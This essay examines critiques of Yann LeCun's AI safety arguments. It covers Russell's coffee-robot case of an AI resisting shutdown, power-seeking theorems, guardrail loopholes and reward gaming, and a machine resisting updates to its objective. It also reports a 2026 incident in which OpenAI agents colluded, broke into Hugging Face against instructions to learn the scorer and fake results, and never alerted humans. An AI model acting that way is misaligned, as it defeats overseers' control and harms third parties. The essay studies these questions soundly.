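# Main criticisms of Yann LeCun's AI safety arguments, and his replies

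## LeCun's case for safety and the dispute over self-preservation

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped create deep learning, the neural-network technology behind current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about AI's risks, but LeCun thinks the fear of a machine takeover is a mistake and has argued this in articles, lectures and social-media threads since at least 2019. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

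LeCun led AI research at Meta for twelve years. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he told Meta's chief executive in November 2025 that he was leaving, then raised a reported $1 billion for his own company. He is executive chairman of the company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which aims to build AI that understands physics, keeps a persistent memory and plans complex actions (Fortune, 2025). This work is relevant to the safety dispute because LeCun expects the same design to be more capable than today's systems and easier to control.

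### Four claims and a design

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, brought together the four claims that make up his case:

- Intelligence brings no drive to dominate. People who fear a robot takeover are projecting human nature onto machines, and even among humans the clever are not especially keen to rule.
- Engineers can build safety in. The right kind of system would pursue goals that people set, inside guardrails that people design, which could make it "safe by construction".
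- Large language models (LLMs) will not reach human-level intelligence by getting bigger. An LLM is a model trained to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve tasks.
- Openness is safer than concentrated control. If a handful of companies own the assistants through which everyone gets information, those companies will control the culture too.

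LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain, so the shortcomings of LLMs can only postpone the question of control. His long-run case therefore depends on AI lacking a drive to dominate and on the guardrails.

LeCun calls the kind of system he advocates objective-driven AI. A plain LLM produces its answer one fragment at a time, whereas an objective-driven system would first use a world model to predict what its actions lead to. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) gives his definition of a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. The machine imagines a sequence of actions, predicts the outcome, and scores it by its distance from the goal and by any guardrail it breaks, then searches for the sequence with the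 best score. LeCun's example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. A coarse plan (reach the airport, catch a plane) sets sub-goals for finer plans (go down to the street, hail a taxi), and guardrails apply at every level. He told the Brown audience that almost none of today's agents (AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal) can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous".

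The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some guardrails that LeCun proposed in 2025, ranging from subservience to humans and empathy to a rule against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He regards them as the machine's equivalent of instincts. He accepts that machines will have drives, but claims that designers get to choose them. In his 2022 design, a module named Intrinsic Cost sets the system's basic drives by scoring how bad a state is for it. A passage from that paper, quoted in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, suggests some candidates, including a full energy supply, curiosity, and influence over the state of the world.

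LeCun wants machines to learn a world model largely from video. Predicting every pixel of the next frame does not work well, because most of the detail is unpredictable. His alternative is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, in which one network learns to reduce its input to an abstract summary and another learns to predict the next summary. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) compares this to the physics of gases, where a simple law relates pressure to temperature without tracking the position of every molecule. The difficulty, which LeCun calls collapse, is that the first network can ignore its input and always return the same summary, which makes prediction trivial and worthless.

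### The Terminator article and the coffee robot

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the argument about dominance in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which Scientific American published in September 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so it supplies the means and never the goal itself. They argue that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and that intelligence happened to serve social dominance among our violent primate ancestors. Since AI systems never went through natural selection, they conclude that the intelligence of these systems can serve whatever goals people set.

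LeCun and Zador use examples from animals to argue that dominance is tied to testosterone more than to intelligence. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals and live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Males of both species, however, fight over mates. LeCun and Zador add that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest.

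I think it is fair to grant them most of the biology. But the argument rules out only one source of self-preservation, an inherited instinct. It leaves open whether a machine could develop the same behaviour in another way, such as the one the critics suggested.

That route is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a capable system the same reasons to stay running and to gain resources and control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching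 the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The best policy is to press the button, even though nobody has programmed the agent with hatred, a love of power or a survival instinct.

LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well and thought it relevant only to a fantasy world, where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines are foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He numbered his replies:

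1. The robot's reason for self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and its owner can then turn it off.
2. Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. A competent designer would also include a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appears, much as education and laws do for people.
4. Physics limits every machine, and its size and needs expose it to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
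5. A second machine, built solely to neutralise the first, will win every time if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

In his point about delivery, LeCun implicitly conceded that the robot has a reason to resist shutdown until the coffee arrives. The point also did little to address tasks with no natural end, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee. The virus and the second machine concern who would win a conflict between people and a machine, not whether the conflict would arise. LeCun gave no evidence for "every time" beyond the general rule about specialists. He relied most on the safeguard terms, and wrote that building such a machine without them would be like building cars without brakes.

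Zador also questioned whether disabling the human would be the robot's best plan. A robot of limited power would risk retaliation, perhaps from protector robots at least as well armed, while an all-powerful one would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Killing people might be a solution, he argued, but so is {642, −638} if the problem is to find two numbers that add up to 4. Russell replied that disabling the human is optimal in the process he had defined, and that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador gives good reasons to doubt that the coffee robot would kill, but Russell's argument is stronger because the forcefield is itself a loss of human control.

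### The coffee example in numbers

An example with invented figures illustrates the disagreement. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, and the human will switch the robot off before delivery with probability 0.05. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it disables the human, delivery is certain and the reward is 1. The designer then adds a safeguard term, a penalty of 0.1 for disabling a human. But the robot can also lock the door to keep the human from the switch, and nobody has thought to penalise that.

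| Plan | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disable the human | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Lock the door | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LeCun is right that a simple penalty term reverses the choice between leaving the human alone and disabling them. The retaliation Zador describes has the same effect if attacking the human carries more than a 5% risk of losing the coffee. But locking the door still gives the best result. The designer can penalise that too once someone notices it, which is the updating LeCun has in mind. The penalty for disabling the human must also exceed the value of the coffee multiplied by the chance of a shutdown. If that chance rises to 0.2, leaving the human alone yields 0.80, while disabling them yields 0.90 even after the penalty.

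LeCun also replied that instrumental sub-goals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, and asked why, otherwise, orangutans do not try to dominate. His claim may well be true of animals, but it fits badly with a machine that searches for the best-scoring plan, where avoiding shutdown counts for exactly as much as it adds to the score. LeCun's own design, objective-driven AI, is such a machine, so it matches Russell's model more closely than an LLM does.

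Russell argued in the thread that it would be a problem if future systems pursued a fixed objective more successfully, and that we can see this without knowing how they will do it. LeCun answered that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their task without regard to the objective. By October 2026 he was commenting on real agents, built by OpenAI, which had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. This is an awkward defence of the technology, because Russell had described a system that does harm, without malice, while doing what someone asked. LeCun's confidence rests on his claim that better engineering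 would have prevented the break-in.

Bengio, who moderated much of the 2019 thread, thought the central question was whether people can handle value misalignment, the gap between a machine's objective and what its makers want. He was not certain they could, but found it reasonable to hope so. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to human existence. Bengio also saw a possible problem with LeCun's second machine, since a defensive robot has weapons and its own objective could be wrong. LeCun answered that he meant something like a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems only.

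### What depends on the environment and the goals

Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, was working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence when the thread appeared. He later criticised both sides for leaving out the environment the agent acts in and the distribution of goals it might have, which together determine how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) supply the missing theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and cite LeCun and Zador's article among the views they set out to test. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose shutdown is a dead end, while an agent that keeps running can settle in any of several other states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, exchanging the reward for shutdown with the reward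 for one of the other states makes staying on best. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours avoiding it. For an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function.

The tendency is stronger when an agent has more options. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the bound to three-quarters in a toy environment with shutdown and three other states where the agent can settle. Intuitively, the largest reward can fall on any of the four states, and only one of them is shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a living player can reach thousands of configurations, so perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying at once the best choice.

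How much this weakens LeCun's argument depends on how reward functions are counted. The theorem gives every rearrangement of rewards equal weight, but designers do not choose objectives at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that does not encourage seeking power in harmful ways. The results also cover only optimal policies in fully observable worlds with a finite number of states, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and, in many real-world tasks, the agent sees only part of the situation. Power is not always worth seeking either, since in one of the paper's environments gaining it is a detour for most goals. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

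Still, the mathematics supports Russell's main point, that a machine with an ordinary goal can resist shutdown in a suitable environment, even without a built-in drive to survive or dominate. LeCun and Zador are right that not every objective leads to this behaviour, and that people choose the objectives.

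## Whether guardrails can be specified

LeCun's case depends on people being able to choose a machine's objectives well, and he admits that nobody yet knows how. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that a system of his design "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and called that safe by construction. He added that designing or training the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. His design makes the machine obey whatever guardrails it has, but most of the critics' objections are about whether those guardrails would be the right ones.

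### How the planner picks a plan

For each candidate plan *a*, the world model predicts the states *ŝ* that the plan will lead to. A task cost *C* measures how far those states fall short of the goal. Each guardrail *G* scores how badly they break one rule, and a weight *w* sets how much that rule counts. A simple way to write the total is:

*J*(*a*) = *C*(*ŝ*) + *w*₁*G*₁(*ŝ*) + *w*₂*G*₂(*ŝ*) + … + *w*ₙ*G*ₙ(*ŝ*)

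The planner chooses the plan with the lowest *J*, carries out the first step or two, and plans again. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) compares this to model-predictive control, which control engineers have used since the 1950s.

The design has a real advantage over an LLM, whose objective comes only from its prompt and its training. Here the stated rules enter into every decision. If the world model foresees a harm and a guardrail flags it, a large enough weight rules the plan out, however much the plan would help with the task. But there are three places where this can go wrong:

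- No guardrail names the harm. Every *G* is then zero, and the plan costs nothing extra.
- A guardrail misjudges an unfamiliar state. Engineers can write a rule about battery charge in ordinary code, but a rule about human suffering probably needs a trained network, which can give wrong scores for states unlike its training examples.
- The world model predicts the wrong outcome. The guardrails score the predicted states, so if the model wrongly expects a pedestrian to step aside, the rule against hitting people adds nothing to the total.

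Larger weights help with none of these, because a large number multiplied by zero is still zero.

The planner's search makes errors in a guardrail more dangerous. Suppose a guardrail catches 99.9% of harmful plans, and any harmful shortcut it misses scores better than the best safe plan. Testers who try harmful plans at random will see one miss in a thousand. But the planner compares all the shortcuts it can find and picks the one that scores best, so it will choose a harmful one if any gets through. If the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful shortcuts gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 shortcuts, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000.

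These figures are invented, real errors are not independent, and many tasks offer no harmful shortcut. But the effect generally runs in the same direction, and one feature of LeCun's design may strengthen it. All its modules are differentiable, so the planner can calculate which small change to a plan would lower the total cost fastest, make that change, and repeat the process. Researchers use the same technique to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an image classifier.

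An obvious defence is for the machine to estimate how reliable its predictions are and avoid plans that rest on unreliable ones. In the 2019 Facebook thread, Bengio praised Russell for working on something like this. LeCun also wants machines to make this estimate, but in his conversation with Manyika he suggested using it in nearly the opposite way. He said that if the outcome of an action is uncertain, the system should take the action and see what happens, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair. He was talking about curiosity and science, where this is good advice, but a robot that follows it near people needs to know beforehand which experiments are harmless.

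### The Intrinsic Cost and its critics

In the 2022 paper, LeCun splits the cost into two modules. The Intrinsic Cost is hard-wired and scores the machine's immediate discomfort. The Trainable Critic predicts what the Intrinsic Cost will be later, and learns to do this from a memory of past states and the costs that followed them. The machine acts to keep the sum of the two low.

Some of the drives he suggests are protective, so the cost would be high near a fire or when the machine is "wielding dangerous tools". Others are social, so the cost would fall when people praise the machine or when it perceives joy in those nearby, and rise when they are in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" to the things that would raise the cost. LeCun describes his paper as a statement of a vision and does not explain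 how to turn perceived joy into a number.

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the motives of brain-like AI, took up that omission in 2023 in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues first that hunger, pain and curiosity give a machine reasons to seek control, an example of instrumental convergence. A hungry machine that expects people not to recharge its battery does better if it sweet-talks them or gets into a position to recharge without asking. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons, because people might hurt it or run out of interesting things for it to do.

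Byrnes rejects two easy fixes, deleting the three drives and treating the machine well. He argues that the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and that a goal as useful as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. He also points out that sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, but treating them well does not make them kind.

Safe behavior would therefore have to come mostly from the social drives, and Byrnes had to guess how LeCun would build them. In Byrnes's version, people rate frames of video from the robot's cameras on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and engineers then freeze it and install it in the Intrinsic Cost. The machine could get a nearly perfect score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on morphine and heroin drips while,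 in their delirium, they thank it over and over. It would have company, praise and joyful humans, and nobody would be in pain. Byrnes doesn't insist on this exact outcome, but he guesses that some failure of the same general kind is pretty likely and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

He then identifies two separate ways the system could fail to generalise, that is, to judge new cases correctly from old ones. The frozen network has to score states unlike any that people labelled. It may, for example, give high scores to films of happy people, in which case the machine could start making its own films and find that certain odd textures raise the score even further. The critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its memory, such as plans that rely on a technology the machine has just invented. In both cases, the machine's own search steers it towards such errors.

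A commenter pointed out that in LeCun's design the Intrinsic Cost receives the machine's abstract summary of the world rather than raw video, which matches the paper's description. Byrnes replied that this might ease the first failure without removing it, and that people would struggle to label summaries they cannot read. He was also puzzled about how a fixed module could keep using summaries that change as the machine learns. This is a serious difficulty, because if a guardrail detects pain by a certain pattern of numbers and further learning gives that pattern a different meaning, the guardrail stops working even though nobody has changed it. Engineers could freeze the summaries as well, but that would limit what the machine can learn.

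Roman Leventov defended part of the design in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). Byrnes had complained that the machine would be torn between selfish and social drives. Leventov answered that people are too, and that a perfectly obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He proposed an extra module, the Altruism Controller, that would record how much each kind of drive usually contributes to plans of a given type. For example, saving battery power might normally determine how a robot moves its arm, while the happiness of the people around it determines its plan for the day. If selfish drives suddenly dominated the daily plan, the module would make the machine reconsider it.

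Leventov concedes that his module could fail and that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter even the "immutable" cost. He adds that the design is not provably safe, but neither are its practical rivals, including the human-feedback training behind today's chatbots. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof, but Byrnes had asked for less, and Byrnes answered that he still had no idea what code to write. The Altruism Controller also depends on the social drives measuring the right thing, so it would not prevent the heroin drips.

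### Loopholes, submission and maternal instincts

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio explains why he doubts that writing the rules in plain language would avoid these problems. He imagines an AI with a main goal G and a safety specification S, which is only approximate because nobody can completely and formally define what is unacceptable. If the AI can easily achieve G without violating S under any interpretation, there is no conflict. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find readings of S that fit the wording but not the intent. Teams of lawyers already do this for companies, and a superhuman AI would be better at it.

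The condition about difficulty means that a guardrail can look flawless for years on easy tasks and first be tested on a hard one, and hard tasks are the main reason for wanting a superhuman machine. Bengio also notes that legislators keep amending the law as companies find gaps in it, and he doubts that people would get many chances to do the same with a superhuman AI.

Hinton argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a talk he gave in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", because a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He thinks most machines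 with this instinct would choose to keep it, because they would not want people to die.

LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years, and gave the guardrails listed earlier, from submission and empathy to simple rules about kitchen knives. He also said that evolution hard-wired parental instinct, which has the side effect of making people nurture helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

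LeCun and Hinton agree that a machine needs built-in drives that favour people. Hinton's version has one advantage, since a machine that cares about people has its own reason to go on caring, whereas a machine with other goals may look for ways around a rule of submission. But Hinton offers no more of a method than LeCun does, and Byrnes's question about what the code would be applies to both. LeCun's animal example shows that a hard-wired drive can produce kindness nobody planned, but it supports his critics equally, because it also shows that such a drive can respond to cues its target happens to share with other things, in this case being small and cute. Submission can also conflict with empathy, for instance when an owner orders the machine to hurt someone, so a designer has to decide in advance which takes priority.

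### Correcting objectives as faults appear

LeCun's main reply is that the objective can be updated, as he proposed for the coffee robot, so nobody has to get it right the first time. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives and argued that societies have long coped with this by using laws to correct the objectives of companies and governments.

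LeCun also compares AI safety to aircraft safety. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023) quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI to worry about turbojet safety in 1920. He expected "iterative refinement", with mistakes that may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. In the 2025 interview he said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he went further in Seoul in October 2026, saying that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

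Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, who interviewed LeCun in 2025, objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass official tests, and that chatbots don't have to because their risks are tiny. The bigger weakness in his argument is that he applies a safety record that engineers built over decades, by learning from crashes, to a machine nobody has built. Each of those crashes destroyed one aircraft, and investigators could then examine the wreckage. The two sides disagree about whether early AI failures would be as limited.

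LeCun expects progress to be gradual, with machines reaching the level of a rat or a cat long before that of a human, which he argues would leave time to learn how to make them safe. Gradual progress would expose crude faults, but it would help less with the loopholes Bengio describes, because a machine as clever as a cat would not find the ones that a cleverer machine would.

In the 2019 thread, LeCun offered Facebook as an example of successful correction. The company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had since stopped using time spent in the app as well. Russell thought this proved his own point, because LeCun had said that only extremely stupid people would put the wrong objective into a super-powerful machine, and his own employer had done so with a system that reached billions of people. LeCun called the story unremarkable, since Facebook had noticed the side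 effects and dealt with them. Both have a point, but the example supports LeCun only where the people in charge notice the harm and want to fix it.

LeCun had said that problems of this kind belong to law and economics and have nothing to do with AI as such, and that a threat to humanity's existence has to be designed on purpose. Russell replied with another example that is harder to answer, fossil-fuel companies, which he described as machines for maximising a fixed objective, profit. He said they had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and run a campaign that outwitted the rest of humanity, though nobody had designed them as a threat. Correction failed because the companies fought it. LeCun had himself cited companies as proof that people can correct superhuman entities, though he had conceded that this "occasionally fails" and called the failures a more immediate existential threat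 than AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, objected to the comparison on different grounds when he and LeCun argued on Twitter in April 2023. LeCun had again appealed to corporate law. Yudkowsky replied that companies are not superintelligent in the relevant sense, because human minds combine poorly. A crowd with spears can overrun one defender, but Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a worldwide team guided by four grandmasters. Yudkowsky doubted that all of Meta's employees together outdid the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. Much economic work does benefit from numbers, so companies really are superhuman at building cars. But finding a flaw in a rule is more like chess, and a company is only about as good at it as its best lawyers. Laws that restrain companies are therefore weak evidence that rules could restrain a machine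 smarter than any lawyer.

LeCun also wrote that, at worst, people would fail to find a way to make such machines safe and would not deploy them. This assumes that the danger starts with deployment, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so from a sandbox.

In 2019 LeCun suggested to Bengio that if machines become clever enough to foil people's attempts to set their objectives, people can build equally clever machines to set them. He likened this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes while a second, the discriminator, learns to spot them. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training the first network against a fixed discriminator does not work, because the first network settles on a single output that gets past the discriminator. A frozen guardrail facing a planner is much like that fixed discriminator.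 A guardrail that keeps learning might do better, but LeCun's 2022 design rules this out.

### Whether anyone can change the objective

In 2019 LeCun said that machines would be much easier to control than people because "we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function". Three years later he wrote that the Intrinsic Cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to stop the machine drifting towards bad behaviour. Taken literally, the later statement rules out the direct modification that he had said would make machines easier to control.

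Leventov suggested a way to reconcile them in the comments on Byrnes's post. He takes "immutable" to mean slow to change. The cost would stay fixed within one version of the machine, and engineers would revise it carefully between versions. This is probably close to what LeCun has in mind, and it resembles how manufacturers update a car's software. But LeCun's wording rules out external modifications as well as learning, and he does not say who would be allowed to change the cost or when.

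The critic does not fill the gap either. In 2019 LeCun said that autonomous machines would need a trainable part in their objective so that their handlers could teach them to behave. The critic is the trainable part of the 2022 design, but it only learns to predict the Intrinsic Cost, so it cannot acquire a value that the fixed part lacks. Handlers could still teach the machine through its drive for praise, since the critic would learn which actions earn praise, but this teaching would depend on the same drive that the heroin drips satisfy.

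Revising the objective between versions also requires the current version to cooperate. A planner scores every future by its current objective. The plans its successor would follow under a new objective will usually score worse by the current one, so the machine has a reason to prevent the change. Byrnes includes this among the effects of instrumental convergence. Designers can and should add a guardrail against interfering with updates, but it would have to recognise every form of interference, including persuasion, and an error in that guardrail is the hardest kind to correct afterwards.

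## Today's language models and LeCun's forecasts about them

Even if engineers completely solved the guardrail problem, LeCun's safety case would apply to objective-driven AI, which AMI Labs is developing but nobody has deployed. The agents that write code and use websites today run on LLMs and lack the guardrails in his design.

LeCun agrees that LLMs lack the protection he proposes. In slides for a January lecture at the University of Washington, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training that teaches an LLM to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In a Facebook exchange with Bengio in February 2026, he called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives.

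Bengio answered that training does give LLMs objectives, but hidden ones. This could happen because an LLM first learns to imitate text by people, who have goals of their own. Companies then reward it for completing tasks, which strengthens any tendency that earns the reward, including some that nobody intended. On LeCun's view, an LLM is unreliable in roughly the way a badly written program is. If Bengio is right, it may also work persistently towards a goal nobody chose, and then the argument about instrumental convergence applies to it too.

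Bengio's alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without having goals or taking actions. It would estimate the probability that a plan would hurt someone, taking its own uncertainty into account, so it could vet an ordinary agent's plans and block the risky ones. Bengio keeps the world model that LeCun considers essential but removes the planner that uses it to pursue a goal. However, today's agents are not Scientist AIs either, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that act.

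### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and some of them attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the models' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

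The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Each exercise requires the agent to exploit one particular weakness in a program, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is impossible in 30 to 40% of cases. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour of the attack, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. That count is approximate, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail.

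LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and blamed the leaky sandboxes on AI labs that lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

His point about the sandboxes fits the evidence well. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its researchers. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It had also given the agents very large budgets for tasks that might be impossible, without the safeguards it uses on its public models. Forlini (2026), in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*, reports that one of OpenAI's safety researchers has since described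 a wide gap between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers.

It is less clear that better sandboxes would be enough. The METR and Redwood investigation did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so its findings cannot confirm that the break-in was entirely preventable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

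The transcripts contradict LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked. Each agent's instructions were to use only the intended weakness, and included a warning that any other approach would fail. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and another decided to go on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked command results to test ways of deceiving the scorer. Some agents gave up their own tasks to gather information for the others. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

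LeCun could answer that the agents also received requests and assignments from one another, and may have taken these as instructions. OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. But this answer works only if "what they've been asked to do" includes what other agents asked.

The break-in supports Bengio's side of the February exchange, because the agents pursued a passing score persistently and against explicit instructions. Agents with a hidden objective would behave this way, though Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The break-in also supports LeCun's complaint about LLMs, since the agents broke a rule written into the prompt. It doesn't support his "zero concerns", however. If LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, companies are relying on sandboxes to contain them, and he thinks many companies build sandboxes badly.

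He can reconcile the two positions by arguing that LLMs are too limited to do great harm. According to 박, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that companies can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. So his reassurance about today's systems depends on his forecasts of what LLMs will be able to do, some of which are now old enough to check.

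### What a model can learn from text

LeCun bases many of his forecasts on how children learn. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he argued that babies acquire most of their background knowledge by watching the world. A driver beside a cliff knows what would happen if the car turned towards the edge, but a machine that learned purely by trial and error would have to drive off thousands of times to find out. He also said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that pushing a table moves the object sitting on it, because no text explains this.

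Within about a year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. LeCun was probably right that few people had ever written the rule down, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Many texts describe objects on ships' tables and trays, or passengers on trains, and a model that predicts such passages well has to pick up rules that the writers didn't state. His interview had by then put the answer into text, which might explain a correct reply to his original question, but not to new versions of it.

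LeCun also makes the argument with numbers. By the age of four, he says, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, around fifty times the amount of text used to train a large LLM in 2024. Dina reports that he made the same comparison in Paris in July 2026. But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what the eye takes in each second repeats the second before, whereas people write down what they think is worth telling. Children who are blind from birth also grow up with common sense. The leading models now learn from images as well as text, so the comparison with text alone no longer describes them.

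LeCun's claims about reliability are better supported. He told Manyika that an LLM can seem amazingly smart and then miss a very basic notion because nobody had trained it on that version of the question. He argued that people can ask an unlimited number of questions, but experts can write training answers only for the common ones.

According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul that AI which depends on learned information does not understand the real world well enough, and that robots will need a new kind of system to cope with actions nobody has trained them for. He may well be right about robots. But the claim that models understand the physical world less well than people do is much weaker than the claim that they would never learn about the table.

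### Whether errors compound

LeCun's best-known technical argument against LLMs is that their errors build up as they write, which a blog post by the software company Lokad summarises as an unrecoverable design flaw. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that no later token can bring it back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.01, this is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

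The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent. LeCun called this a very strong assumption in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In practice, errors cluster around a few risky decisions, such as the choice of method for a proof, and almost never occur in the many tokens that only finish a word or a stock phrase.

The formula also assumes that nobody repairs an error. Suppose instead that a check after each step catches a share *c* of the errors and never rejects correct work, and that the system redoes a failed step until it passes. The chance of an error getting through at each step is then *e*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *ec*). With *e* still at 0.01, the chance of finishing without an error becomes:

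| Share of errors caught | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 36% |

The chance of success still falls exponentially, as LeCun says. But a check that catches 99% of errors lets the system take about a hundred times as many steps before the chance drops to the same level, so the formula sets no fixed limit on what an LLM can do.

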